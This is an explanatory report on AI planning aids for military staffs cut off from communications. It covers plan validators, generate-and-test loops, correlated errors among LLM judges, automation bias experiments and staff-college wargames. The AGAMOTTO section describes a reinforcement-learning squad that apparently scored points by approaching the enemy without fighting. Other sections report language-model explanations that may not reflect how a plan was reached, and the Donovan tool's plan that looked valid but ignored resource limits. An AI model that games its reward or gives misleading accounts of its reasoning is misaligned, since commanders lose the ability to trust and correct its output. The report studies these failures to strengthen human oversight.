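$$t = \frac{L}{v} = \frac{3 \text{ km}}{10 \text{ km/h}} = 18 \text{ minutes}$$

to pass any point, so the plan fails. A captain can do this sum on a notepad. A program can do it for every movement in three plans in less than a second, and it doesn't get tired at four in the morning.

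### Orders and law

Some orders are easy to convert into rules because they consist of lines on a map, times and numbers. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) describes languages for writing such rules precisely, such as rules listing which types of action need prior authorisation. A checker then blocks any rule-breaking action before the software can carry it out.

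The checker has to look at the plan's entries together. Kekatos et al. (2026), who work on software agents for military staffs, point out in *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* that a single action rarely breaks an obligation by itself. For example, the brigade's order might forbid anyone to cross a certain line until the artillery stops firing on the far side. One entry in the aid's plan has a company crossing at 0500, and another extends the artillery fire to 0510. Each entry is acceptable alone, so the checker has to track both place and time to find the fault.

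Legal judgement is much harder to automate. *ARMOR 2025* (2026), a set of test questions based on military doctrine, found that language models were more reliable at picking out facts, such as a stated constraint or a sign of hostile intent, than at weighing competing values, such as when applying proportionality under uncertainty. Proportionality is the rule that the civilian harm expected from an attack must not be excessive compared with the military advantage. So a local model may help notice that a clinic stands 200 metres from a target, but an officer should decide what that means for the attack. *ARMOR 2025* recommends a separate compliance checker that flags its uncertainty and passes the decision to a human, who in a cut-off headquarters may be a captain who can't reach a lawyer.

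### Formal plan validation

A formal validator follows a plan step by step and tests whether each action is possible when it is due. It needs a description of the world in a strict notation, usually the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). One file lists the actions, with the conditions each requires and the changes it makes. A second file gives the starting situation and the goal.

For TigerClaw, one action might be "cross", which requires that the unit is at the bridge on the near bank, that the bridge is standing, and that the unit's heaviest vehicle is within the weight limit. Its effect is to move the unit to the far bank. Let $s_0$ be the set of facts that hold at the start. For each action $a_i$, the validator checks that the required facts hold and then updates the set:

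$$\text{pre}(a_i) \subseteq s_{i-1}, \qquad s_i = \big(s_{i-1} \setminus \text{del}(a_i)\big) \cup \text{add}(a_i).$$

Here $\text{pre}$ is the set of facts the action requires, $\text{del}$ the facts it makes false and $\text{add}$ the facts it makes true. After the last action, the validator checks that every fact in the goal $G$ now holds, $G \subseteq s_n$. The checker in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026) first tests that each action is written correctly, then validates the plan in this way, and rejects it if it fails at any stage.

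Suppose a plan has the fuel trucks refill the tanks on the far bank at step four but cross the river only at step six. A tired reader could easily miss the error if the plan is written in fluent prose. A validator stops at step four because the trucks are still on the near bank.

A plan is "valid" only according to the two files. If the starting situation lists Wolf as standing, a plan that uses Wolf will pass even if Wolf is no longer standing. If nobody wrote a rule about weight, a plan that sends a 67-tonne tank across a footbridge can also pass.

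Writing PDDL files takes skill, and a local model isn't a dependable substitute for an engineer. In *PDDLCoder* (2026), which tested downloadable models, Google's Gemma 4 31b wrote PDDL without syntax errors in 92.5% of cases, GLM 4.7 Flash in 37.7% and Llama 4 Scout in 6.6%. *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models* (Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher, 2026) tested whether such models could correct faulty rule files. With the setting that made the best repairs overall, the corrected files passed 82% of tests on average, but only 6% in one domain. A unit should therefore carry tested rules and be wary of letting a local model rewrite them in the field.

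A plan written in ordinary English also has to be translated into formal actions. In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (2025), GPT-5 translated plans into a formal notation and correctly judged their validity about 96% of the time. But some translations that passed the check didn't fully capture the intent of the original plan, so the validator had approved a slightly different plan. COA-GPT avoids most of this problem because its commands come from a short fixed list.

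### Generate and test

A validator can also help a language model revise a rejected plan. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) proposes a loop in which the model writes a candidate plan and a group of checkers, called critics, examines it. Hard critics test correctness, such as the timeline and the use of resources, while soft critics assess matters such as style. A controller program combines their objections into a new request, and the model tries again. The loop ends when every hard critic passes the plan or the system reaches a limit on attempts.

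They argued for this design because language models planned badly by themselves. In their tests, only about 12% of GPT-4's plans could be carried out and reached the goal. When a validator called VAL returned the errors to the model, it solved 82% of block-stacking problems within 15 rounds and 70% of logistics problems. It solved only about 10% of block-stacking problems with disguised names.

A language model's criticism of its own answers was a poor replacement for VAL. On graph colouring problems, where connected points must have different colours, GPT-4 did worse when it criticised its own answers than when it answered only once, because it failed to recognise correct answers and went on to produce wrong ones.

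Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures*, tested the loop on four kinds of scheduling problem with a limit of ten rounds. GPT-4o's success rate rose from 56% to 83% on finding meeting times and from 3% to 40% on planning trips between cities. Any plan the critics accept is guaranteed to satisfy their rules, but the loop can end without one, as it did for 60% of the trips. A light laptop needed nearly two minutes per answer in the EdgeRunner timings, so ten rounds would take 19 minutes and might still produce no plan.

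The best LLMs have improved greatly since 2024 and can now solve many planning problems. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested several models on 360 new and much harder problems. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, while the best conventional planning program solved 234 and GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, solved none. With all the names in the problems replaced by random strings, Gemini still solved 231.

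These results strengthen the case for generating plans with a language model, but the plans still need a checker. Gemini failed on 115 of the problems, and the researchers ran every plan through VAL and threw out the invalid ones. A battalion with a smaller model should expect more failures. DeepSeek-R1, one of the models tested, needs over 1,000 GiB of graphics memory, whereas the conventional planners ran on one processor core with 8 GiB of ordinary memory. A laptop that struggles to run a good language model can easily run a conventional planner if someone has written the files.

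Formal tools also seem to help smaller models most. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), a PDDL-based system raised GPT-5-mini's average success rate on a planning benchmark from 77% to 92% but made almost no difference to Gemini 3 Flash, which was already at 97%.

Ruling out illegal steps doesn't ensure that a plan reaches its goal. In *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (2025), models given only valid moves to choose from solved none of the puzzles. GPT-5-mini made 47 valid moves on average and got about six moves closer to the solution. A battalion could likewise obey every rule in the file and drive all night without leaving the near bank.

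### A second plan and a red team

The staff can also check the plan by comparing it with a second plan from a different source. If the aid masses the tanks at Bobcat and the second plan avoids Bobcat, the staff knows which part to examine. The staff learns less when the plans agree, particularly if language models wrote both.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially when they are accurate or share a developer or base design. A battalion that uses EdgeRunner 20B would therefore gain little from checking its plans with gpt-oss-20b, the model EdgeRunner 20B is built on.

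The same weakness affects systems in which one model grades another. *Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (2026) describes a planner that runs near the front, with a second language model that checks each plan for compliance with policy and fit with the mission's intent. A panel of several judges sounds safer. But Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten such judges. The usual formula for the number of independent opinions that $n$ correlated ones are worth gives

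$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho} = \frac{10}{1 + 9 \times 0.21} \approx 3.5,$$

which matches their own estimate. At that correlation, two judges are worth about 1.7 independent ones, and no number of judges is worth more than five. Greater confidence doesn't help much either. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a different kind of judging software.

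A conventional planner or an officer with a map is a better source for the second plan, because each is likely to make different mistakes from the aid. The officer should sketch her plan before she sees the aid's. Even a ten-minute sketch with one arrow per company is enough to show whether both plans rely on the same bridge.

A human red team, which can be a single officer, plays the enemy and tries to defeat the plan. This is the traditional staff wargame applied to the aid's plan, and it is the best offline check on intent. The officer can ask what the companies would do if Lion were empty, or if the enemy blew up every bridge as soon as the first tank was across. But she needs information of her own. *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024) questions the value of putting a human in the loop who can't verify the answer, and a red team that knows only what the aid has displayed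 is in much the same position.

### AGAMOTTO

Simulation could do part of the red team's job. In *AGAMOTTO*, Corbett (2026), of the Army Cyber Institute at West Point, tested whether small-unit leaders could run simulations on local hardware. AGAMOTTO is a prototype intended for the Army's NGC2 programme. It connects the Tactical Assault Kit, a map and planning application that US forces already use widely, to a combat simulator called RIDE. In one mode, the leader draws a route and watches a simulated squad follow it. In the other, the software searches for a plan by itself.

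Corbett used a gaming computer with an Nvidia RTX 5090 graphics card, which costs about $4,000 to $5,000, and required results within six hours. In the scenario, a squad of about ten soldiers has to destroy an enemy squad of similar size in a mock village at Fort Irwin. Both sides have small arms but no vehicles, artillery or aircraft.

To find a plan, the software uses reinforcement learning: it tries actions, collects points, and gradually favours the actions that earn more. It tries to maximise the total

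$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{t+k},$$

where $r_{t+k}$ is the reward $k$ steps ahead and $\gamma$, here 0.99, makes later rewards count for less. The squad earned 5 points for destroying the enemy squad and lost 5 if the enemy destroyed it. Each enemy soldier killed was worth 0.45 and each friendly soldier lost cost 0.50. The squad also gained 0.002 for each decision that took it closer to the enemy, and lost 0.0008 for moving away and 0.002 for bumping into something. An attempt, or episode, lasted at most 5,000 steps.

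He trained five variants: a baseline and four others that each changed one thing about it.

| Variant | Change | Average score | Training time (minutes) | Kills per episode | Friendly losses per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | None | 7.75 | 229 | 0 | 0 |
| No curiosity | No bonus for exploring unfamiliar situations | 8.20 | 155 | 0 | 0 |
| Lower learning rate | Smaller adjustments after each trial | 1.77 | 209 | 0 | 1.00 |
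| Shorter horizon | Learns from shorter stretches of action | 8.66 | 212 | 0 | 0 |
| No squad rewards | No points for individual kills and losses | 2.04 | 211 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

All five training runs finished within six hours. Rewards rose and then levelled off in most of them, as they usually do in successful training. Yet four of the five runs produced no kills, and Corbett counts none of them as a success.

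The list of rewards suggests that the points came largely from approaching the enemy. A squad that moved closer at each of 5,000 steps would collect 10 points without firing a shot. Destroying ten enemy soldiers without loss would earn 5 + (10 × 0.45) = 9.5 points and end the episode. A distant victory also counts for little during training, because at $\gamma = 0.99$ a reward 500 steps ahead is worth less than 1% of its face value. (Corbett's text mentions a small penalty for every step, which would reduce the total for a slow approach, but his list of rewards doesn't include one.) His own explanation is that training settled too early on routes that were better than similar routes but worse than some quite different plan.

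The baseline's score of 7.75 and the last variant's score of 2.04 do not show which performed better, because they come from different reward functions. The last variant earned nothing for an individual kill. Doubling every reward would double every score without changing the best behaviour, so a score can be interpreted only alongside the function that produced it.

Rescoring everything with one function wouldn't solve the problem. If the kills and losses in the table are individual soldiers, the last variant would gain about 0.2 points under the baseline's rules and reach roughly 2.2. The only squad that killed an enemy would still rank far below three squads that killed nobody. A high score shows only that the software was good at earning points under the scoring rules, so a staff officer should ask for kills, losses, times and ground taken instead.

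This early study covers one task in one village, and the learning software received only the coordinates of the squad and the objective. In RIDE, soldiers can't enter buildings, take cover in them, call for artillery or send someone ahead to look. Corbett hadn't yet done a user study, so there is no evidence about whether AGAMOTTO helps a leader plan faster or better. He suggests, but hasn't tested, starting the search from the leader's own plan. That might save time, but the result would be less useful as a second opinion because both plans would start from the same route.

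### How far to trust a simulation

AGAMOTTO's simpler mode worked, with a simulated squad following the leader's route. Corbett says the simulator can estimate movement times and the ranges at which the squads would engage each other. These estimates depend mostly on distance, speed and line of sight, so the staff can check them against a map or a test drive.

Predictions of who would win are much less reliable. Validating a combat model requires comparing its predictions with real events. Engineers can do this for a missile by firing it, but nobody can repeat a battle. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) cites research showing that few tactical or operational models that aren't based on physics have been adequately validated. Commanders still use them to think through a problem, which is reasonable as long as they don't treat the output as a forecast.

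Running the simulation more often doesn't fix a wrong assumption. If the simulator is off by a constant amount $b$ and each run varies randomly by about $\sigma$, the average of $n$ runs differs from the truth by

$$b \pm \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

Averaging a hundred runs makes the random part of the error ten times smaller, so the result looks more precise, but it is still off by $b$.

The danger is greatest when the planner and the simulator share a wrong assumption. Suppose the TigerClaw aid drafts a plan that keeps the tanks out of range of the enemy artillery, on the assumption that the artillery will stay where it is. If the simulator also keeps the artillery in place, the plan might win a hundred runs out of a hundred, but none of those runs will show what happens if the artillery moves. A shared map, table of weapon ranges or prediction of the enemy's plan can hide errors in the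 same way.

The staff can change one assumption at a time instead of repeating the same run. If the plan succeeds with the artillery in place but fails when one unit moves 3 km east, the commander learns that the plan depends on that unit's position, and the scouts know to watch it.

### Confidence scores and explanations

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco reported in July 2026 that tools to detect AI failures automatically, or to warn operators of them, generally don't exist yet. Constraint checkers and validators are a partial exception. They find plans that break a written rule, but they can't detect that a model has misread a photograph or invented an enemy company.

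Many AI tools display a confidence score. The score is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the statements marked "90%" are true. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco call such estimates "often dubious", because a tool can report a wrong classification with high confidence. A unit can test calibration before it deploys by comparing scores with known answers, but the result may not hold against a new enemy on new ground. If the aid uses yesterday's photograph to give 95% confidence that Bridge Wolf is standing, that score doesn't account for anything that happened overnight.

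Probasco and colleagues suggest presenting such estimates in a form the user can examine. Instead of predicting a 90% chance of an uprising, a display could state that unrest followed in 90% of past cases with the same three indicators. The user can then ask how many cases there were and whether they resemble this one.

A language model's written explanation, such as the self-assessment in each COA-GPT plan, can fit the user's expectations without reflecting how the model reached its answer. Such explanations look more helpful because they give reasons in plain English, but Probasco and colleagues cite an experiment in which explanations made people more likely to accept wrong advice.

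The aid's explanation is still useful as a list of claims to check. If it gives Bobcat's 70-tonne capacity as the reason a plan is feasible, the reviewer should check that figure in the engineer's notes and give the explanation itself no weight as evidence.

### A time budget

Checking has to finish before the companies move. Suppose six hours remain before the attack. By the one-third rule, headquarters gets 120 minutes.

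The reviewer's work can be measured in claims, meaning statements that she can find to be true or false, such as "Bobcat bears 67 tonnes" or "the last vehicle is across by 0520". If the aid produces three plans with 25 claims each and a claim takes two minutes, one reviewer needs

$$3 \times 25 \times 2 = 150 \text{ minutes.}$$

At two minutes each, the staff would need 150 minutes to check all 75 claims, half an hour more than headquarters has for everything, including the commander's decision and writing orders. If automated checks settle 45 of the claims, the remaining 30 take 60 minutes, which leaves the staff an hour for the rest of its work.

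These numbers are only illustrative, and a unit should measure its own with a stopwatch during an exercise. At three minutes a claim, the reviewer would need 225 minutes without the software and 90 with it. A second reviewer, if the staff could spare one, would cut the 60 minutes to 30. If all three plans share the same ten claims about the enemy and the river, the reviewer has 55 claims to check instead of 75, which takes 110 minutes even without the software.

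The time saved depends on the software settling claims properly. It will mostly handle ranges, times and stocks, so the 30 claims left for the reviewer will include the hardest, such as whether the enemy will counterattack. Some of these may take far longer than two minutes. If five of the 45 automated answers rest on expired reports, the reviewer has to check those too, which adds ten minutes.

Machine time is also a constraint. Ten rounds of generate-and-test for each of three plans would take the light laptop 57 minutes, nearly all of the spare hour. The fastest AGAMOTTO variant took 155 minutes to train, which is within Corbett's six-hour limit but longer than the headquarters' share of it.

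Because time is so short, the reviewer should first check the claims that would rule out a plan if they were false, beginning with whether its bridge is still standing. If the Wolf bridge is down, the staff can drop the plan that needs it, which saves the reviewer up to 48 minutes of checking that plan's other 24 claims.

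## How well people review machine-made plans

Automated checks leave the hardest claims in a plan to a person, and armed forces put a lot of weight on that person. When critics worry about machine-made plans, the usual answer is that a human approves each one, so the judgement remains human. Spelled out, the argument is:

1. The reviewer sees the facts that matter.
2. She has time to weigh them.
3. She can recognise an error in the plan.
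4. She is free to refuse it.
5. So when she approves a plan, the decision reflects her judgement and not only the machine's.

The argument is good if its premises are true. But the signature on an approved order doesn't show whether they are, and losing communications makes each of them harder to satisfy.

People reviewing machine-made plans can trust them too much or too little. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence or without looking for any. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, warn that it erodes people's control over systems they are formally in charge of. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when there is good reason to think it better than one's own judgement.

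Air defence crews have both relied too much on automated systems and wrongly rejected their output. In 2003, two accidents with the Patriot missile killed three people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes them partly to an error in an automated aid and partly to an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. In 1988, the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output.

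### The four premises when the links are down

A reviewer often sees only a summary of the facts. Small Wars Journal (2026) describes a team of AI agents for mission analysis. Some agents analysed the scenario, another combined their work, and a last one, which had no direct access to the original scenario, turned the results into a briefing. If an earlier agent had left out a minefield on the road to Bridge Bobcat, the briefing agent could not have restored it, and a commander who read only the briefing would not have known to ask. An engineer might still tell him about the mines if communications were working, but if they were cut off, he would learn of them only if the original report was in the vehicle and somebody read it.

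The usual account of automation bias assumes that contrary evidence exists and that the user ignores it or doesn't look for it. This account fits less clearly when communications are cut off, because even a careful officer may have no evidence to check the plan against, and a bad plan then goes through.

There are few reliable figures on how long reviewers take. Early press reports about Lavender, an Israeli system that helped generate targets in Gaza, claimed that its operators had only seconds to decide on a strike. Kahn and colleagues think this was probably incorrect, and that the way Israel used Lavender reflected the level of confidence its commanders had chosen to accept. When the TigerClaw battalion's radio is jammed, each claim takes longer to check, but the hour of the attack stays the same. A question that one call would have answered now requires searching through paper or sending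 a scout.

People need to know a subject to recognise errors in it, but they seem to use these tools most where they know least. *Human-Machine Planning* (Chapa and Cantu, 2025) reports on exercises at the US Marine Corps Command and Staff College, where an Army artillery officer said he was much keener to use a language model when he had to play a logistics or information planner. That is a sensible way to learn the basics of an unfamiliar job, but someone new to the job is poorly placed to notice mistakes in the answers. A battalion that has taken casualties or split its headquarters will have officers filling in for each other, and without a link they can't ask a specialist elsewhere.

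An aid's good record also makes its errors harder to catch. Kahn and colleagues cite a research review that found people made significantly more automation-bias errors with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation of varying accuracy. A staff that has used a reliable aid for months over a good link may therefore have stopped checking its plans closely by the time the link fails. The aid then works from ageing data, but its plans look the same as before.

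Lack of time can make it hard for a commander to refuse a plan, even though they always have the authority to do so. If the plan arrives two hours before the tanks have to move, refusing it means planning by hand, which the staff may be out of practice at. A commander who is cut off can't ask the brigade for more time or a second opinion, and has to take responsibility for the refusal alone. Research cited by Kahn and colleagues finds that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action. If letting the aid's plan through feels like the passive choice, a tired officer would be more likely to approve it, although nobody seems to have tested this idea on planners.

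Defenders of human approval can fairly reply that commanders already approve plans they didn't write. The TigerClaw commander's staff draws up three plans, and he may have twenty minutes to choose among them, yet everyone agrees that the decision is his.

A reviewer doesn't have to have written the plan, but the commander in this example knows a good deal about the people who did. He has worked with his operations officer for a year and knows that she underestimates how long a crossing takes. He can ask which plans she threw out and why. Her staff has argued through the plan move by move, so it understands the plan well enough to change it at three in the morning. None of this requires a radio, because she is sitting next to him. When an aid drafts the plan in seconds, the staff doesn't gain the same understanding of it. The commander can put the same questions to a language model, but its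 answers may not reflect how it arrived at the plan. How informed his approval is therefore depends largely on what his staff did while the aid was drafting.

### Experiments on taking advice

The largest relevant experiment, by Horowitz and Kahn, surveyed 9,000 adults from the general public in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Each person had to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy's. They completed five practice rounds with feedback, then ten real rounds in which parts of the aircraft were hidden and they had 7 or 10 seconds to answer.

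In most rounds, the participant answered, received a recommendation supposedly from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could then keep or change the answer. The adviser was described either as extensively tested and trained for the task or as still in testing and training. The advice was right or wrong at random.

People changed their answer 23% of the time. When the advice came from an AI, the likelihood of a change depended on the person's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it. The estimated rate was 20% for people with the least background, peaked at 25% for those with somewhat more, and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

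Changing an answer could be the right choice, since the advice was sometimes correct. It may have been sensible for many of these people, who averaged 2.65 correct answers in 5 practice rounds, when guessing would have averaged 2.5. People who did well in practice changed their answers less. After AI advice, those with a perfect practice score switched 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for those who got every round wrong.

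Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. The paper's summary tables give switching rates of 14% for cadets and 23% for the comparison group, but its text gives 6.5% and 11.6%, and the paper does not reconcile the two sets. In both, the cadets switched about 60% as often as the comparison group.

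To isolate automation bias, the researchers looked at the easier rounds, where participants could confirm the right answer from the picture. The public followed wrong AI advice in 9% of these rounds, and the cadets were less than half as likely to do so (Defense One, 2026).

The cadets also paid attention to how well tested the adviser was. They switched 8.5% of the time when it had been tested extensively and 4.6% when it was still in testing, while the public's rates were almost identical at 11.7% and 11.4%. The cadets switched about as often when the advice came from an algorithm (6.5%) as when it came from a human (6.1%), which gives some support to the view that reviewing a machine's work is much like reviewing a colleague's.

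Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI may explain the cadets' better results, but say they can't prove it. The cadets may simply have ignored bad advice because they could see the answer for themselves, since they got 77% of the practice rounds right and the public got 52%. In that case, the best protection against a bad plan is being good at planning, and a course on AI would be a poor substitute. Timing may also matter, because the public took the survey in 2022, three years before the cadets and before most people had used a chatbot.

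Serving personnel have also shown the opposite failing, trusting an aid too little. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, describes two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a close replica of a real targeting aid. Its abstract, reprinted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. Adding explanations reduced the aversion and led participants to evaluate the recommendations more thoughtfully. One reader of Schneier's post wonders whether the participants behaved differently because they knew they were under scrutiny. The Australian Army Research Centre also reports, from simulations of decisions about lethal force, that users may disregard an aid's data entirely.

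These findings are reassuring about targeting but may not apply to planning. An officer who distrusts a proposed target can decline to strike, often without consequence, but one who distrusts a plan for a river crossing still has to get the battalion across by dawn. Because rejecting a plan creates more difficulty than rejecting a target, one would expect officers to do it less often.

### Trials with planning staffs

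Staff colleges have come closer to the real task, though with much weaker measurements. *Accelerating Decision-Making*, published in Small Wars Journal, is an account by an instructor and two student officers who helped run a wargame at the US Army's Command and General Staff College. A language model decided the outcome of each turn.

In the third turn, a friendly battalion of three companies had to pin down an enemy force of more than five. The model left the friendly side with 75% of its combat power and the enemy with 40%. The staff thought this was too optimistic and asked for the reasoning. The model replied that it had counted the full effect of the aircraft and artillery supporting the attack, whereas the officers had been assuming, without realising it, that their effect would be marginal. The staff then ran the turn again with weaker support:

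| Air support | Artillery | Friendly combat power left |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | Effective | 75% |
| Effective | Marginal | 65% |
| Marginal | Effective | 70% |
| Marginal | Marginal | 55% |

The reruns showed that the model's answers moved in the expected direction, and they usefully exposed a hidden assumption. The article concludes that this proved the model's logic sound, but the staff tested the model by asking the same model again, which couldn't show whether 75% was realistic. The article doesn't mention repeating any run with the same inputs, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

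The officers dropped their initial doubt after hearing a fluent explanation, without consulting any independent source. They may have been right to do so. But a battalion that can't radio for aircraft or artillery would be closer to the bottom row of the table, and its officers' initial pessimism would have been more accurate.

In the Marine trials, held during the 2024–25 academic year, the college gave a small number of students a language model in four of its five planning exercises. Usage records and surveys showed that students used it mostly early on, especially in mission analysis, and less as the plan developed. Students who kept using it in the later stages said they got better answers, though they may have been the most skilled users. In the final exercise, many officers worked in their own specialties and often found the model's output redundant. Chapa and Cantu also noticed that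 students tended to ask each other questions rather than ask the model. The trials recorded how much people used the tool and what they thought of it, but not how many of its errors they caught.

The clearest description of a staff accepting a bad plan is in *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026), from the US Army War College. It describes a game on July 18, 2025, in which one team had Donovan, a Scale AI planning tool that ran OpenAI's GPT-4o on a classified network. The team asked Donovan for solutions as soon as the rules allowed. Donovan's plan looked valid but ignored resource limits, and the players took thirty minutes of play to notice. Even then, one of them defended it, saying, "The machine said it was okay." The team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

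Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence "anecdotal and experiential". They had one team and one plan, with no comparison group. Teams without any software also get attached to bad plans, so the game can't show how much of the delay Donovan caused. The player's remark is still hard to explain without automation bias, because he made it after the team had found the flaw.

The tools in these trials were also immature. None of the six AI tools in a separate Air Force planning experiment was ready for operational use, according to Breaking Defense (2026). Better models will presumably make fewer mistakes, but if the research on highly accurate automation applies here, staffs will be worse at catching the rest.

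None of these accounts describes participants reviewing a plan while cut off from outside help. The closest is the control condition in the aircraft experiment, in which Kahn and colleagues told the cadets that their team couldn't reach them. Those cadets got no advice and no chance to revise their answer, so they had nothing to review. Wilcox and Metcalf describe the situation that needs studying, but only in a fictional scene. Jamming has cut an officer off from the ground unit that could verify a machine's recommendation, and she has to accept or reject it. A colleague tells her that the system was almost always right in training.

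### Options the reviewer never sees

In all these studies the reviewer judges what is on the screen, but the aid may already have made a mistake in selecting what to show. War on the Rocks (2026) uses targeting to distinguish the two problems. In ordinary automation bias, a commander sees several plausible targets and gives too much weight to the one the machine recommends. In what the article calls a "triage trap", the software filters out the alternatives and presents a single best target, so the commander's only task is to approve it.

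The same can happen with routes. TigerClaw has four bridges, and the battalion can use any combination of them, from a single bridge to all four. That gives

$$2^4 - 1 = 15$$

possible combinations. If the aid displays three plans that each use a different combination, the commander never sees the other twelve. Now suppose the database wrongly lists Bobcat as destroyed. Eight of the fifteen combinations include Bobcat, so a single bad entry removes more than half the options before anyone starts reviewing. The three plans on the screen may all be perfectly sound. The staff could check every claim in them and find nothing wrong, because the mistake is in the plans that are missing.

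With working communications, a neighbouring unit might mention that it drove over Bobcat an hour ago. A cut-off staff would have to think to ask why no plan uses Bobcat. The staff is more likely to ask if the aid lists what it ruled out, with the reason for each and the age of the report behind it.

Planners sometimes narrow their thinking without the software causing it. In another War College exercise, on July 1, 2025, Army strategists drafted a US response to a Chinese cyberattack. Neither they nor the AI brought up Taiwan, and someone from outside the group had to point out the omission. The AI failed to widen the group's thinking, as Wilcox and Metcalf say, but it probably didn't cause the omission, because the facilitator remarked that student proposals had been leaving out Taiwan ever since it dropped out of the news.

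Users can also narrow what the model considers. In the Command and General Staff College wargame, a prompt that listed every friendly action consistently produced results that favoured the friendly side. A shorter prompt with only the main effort and key tasks produced outcomes that the staff found more realistic. This was the staff's impression from a single comparison, but it suggests that a staff that describes its preferred plan in great detail may get an overly favourable assessment of it.

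### Why the approval rate is misleading

A headquarters can easily track how often its officers approve the aid's plans, but the approval rate can be a badly misleading measure of whether they are reviewing those plans properly.

Let $f$ be the share of plans with a serious flaw, $d$ the share of flawed plans that reviewers catch, and $r$ the share of sound plans they wrongly reject. The share of plans they approve, $A$, and the share of approved plans that are flawed, $E$, are

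$$A = f(1-d) + (1-f)(1-r), \qquad E = \frac{f(1-d)}{A}.$$

Suppose that with good communications 20% of plans are flawed, and reviewers catch 60% of those while rejecting 10% of the sound ones. Out of 100 plans, they approve 8 flawed and 72 sound. Then the link fails. Old data doubles the share of flawed plans to 40%, and reviewers with fewer sources catch only 40% of them. They now approve 24 flawed plans and 54 sound ones. The figures are invented, but the arithmetic is worth following because the two changes affect the approval rate in opposite directions:

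| Conditions | Plans flawed | Flawed plans caught | Plans approved | Flawed share of approved plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connected | 20% | 60% | 80% | 10% |
| More flaws, same reviewing | 40% | 60% | 70% | 23% |
| Same flaws, weaker reviewing | 20% | 40% | 84% | 14% |
| Cut off | 40% | 40% | 78% | 31% |

Reviewers reject more plans because more are flawed, but they also review less effectively and let more flawed plans through. The approval rate therefore falls by only two percentage points, even though the number of flawed plans that become orders triples.

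To bring the share of approved plans that are flawed back down to 10% while cut off, the reviewers would have to catch 85% of flawed plans, much more than they caught with every source available. They would then approve only 60% of all plans. So if the approval rate hardly changes after the link fails, the commander has reason to worry that more of the approved plans are flawed.

Reviewers need to get better at telling sound plans from flawed ones, and telling them to be more suspicious isn't enough. Suppose the cut-off reviewers reject a third of the plans they would otherwise have approved, without judging them any more accurately. They now approve 16 flawed plans and 36 sound ones. Fewer bad orders go out, but 31% of the approved plans are still flawed, and the reviewers have rejected 18 more sound plans that the staff must replace by hand.

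### Remedies

The most common advice is to think before consulting the machine. Wilcox and Metcalf recommend this, and it takes only a few minutes. The Modern War Institute describes a training rotation in which the plans officer worked out courses of action at the map with the commander and the operations officer, without asking the AI for any. The staff used the AI as a coach instead. The participants were pleased with the result, but no second staff asked the AI for courses of action as a comparison.

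The experiments don't settle whether answering first protects people from the machine's influence either. In the aircraft studies, everyone answered before seeing the advice, so there is no comparison group that saw the advice first. The public still changed 23% of their answers, so answering first didn't stop the advice from influencing them. The War College had also discouraged the Donovan team from using AI at the outset, because of what it had seen in earlier games, but the team still became attached to the machine's plan. A vague instruction to think first may be too weak. A written plan, such as the ten-minute sketch suggested earlier, is probably better.

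None of these trials tested whether showing officers rival options, the obvious answer to the triage trap, helps them catch flaws. Rival options also take time to review, and three plans from one model may share the same mistake. Chapa and Cantu recommend fixed points at which the team must compare its own analysis with the AI's. They want people to use the tool more, but the comparison would also expose the tool's errors, provided the team has done its own analysis by then.

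Explanations are a riskier remedy. In the Israeli experiments, they reduced aversion to machine advice, which helps if officers are rejecting good advice. But a staff that already accepts too much needs to be more skeptical, and CSET warns that language models can make wrong advice easier to accept.

Training has the best evidence behind it, though the evidence is indirect. The cadets made fewer errors than the public, and in the nine-country survey the people with the most AI background switched least. But a little knowledge may be worse than none, since reliance on AI advice rose from 20% to 25% with increasing AI background before it fell. The survey compared different people and didn't follow anyone through a course, so it doesn't establish what training does. Still, there is reason to doubt that a one-hour introduction to the aid, full of successful examples, will make anyone a better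 reviewer.

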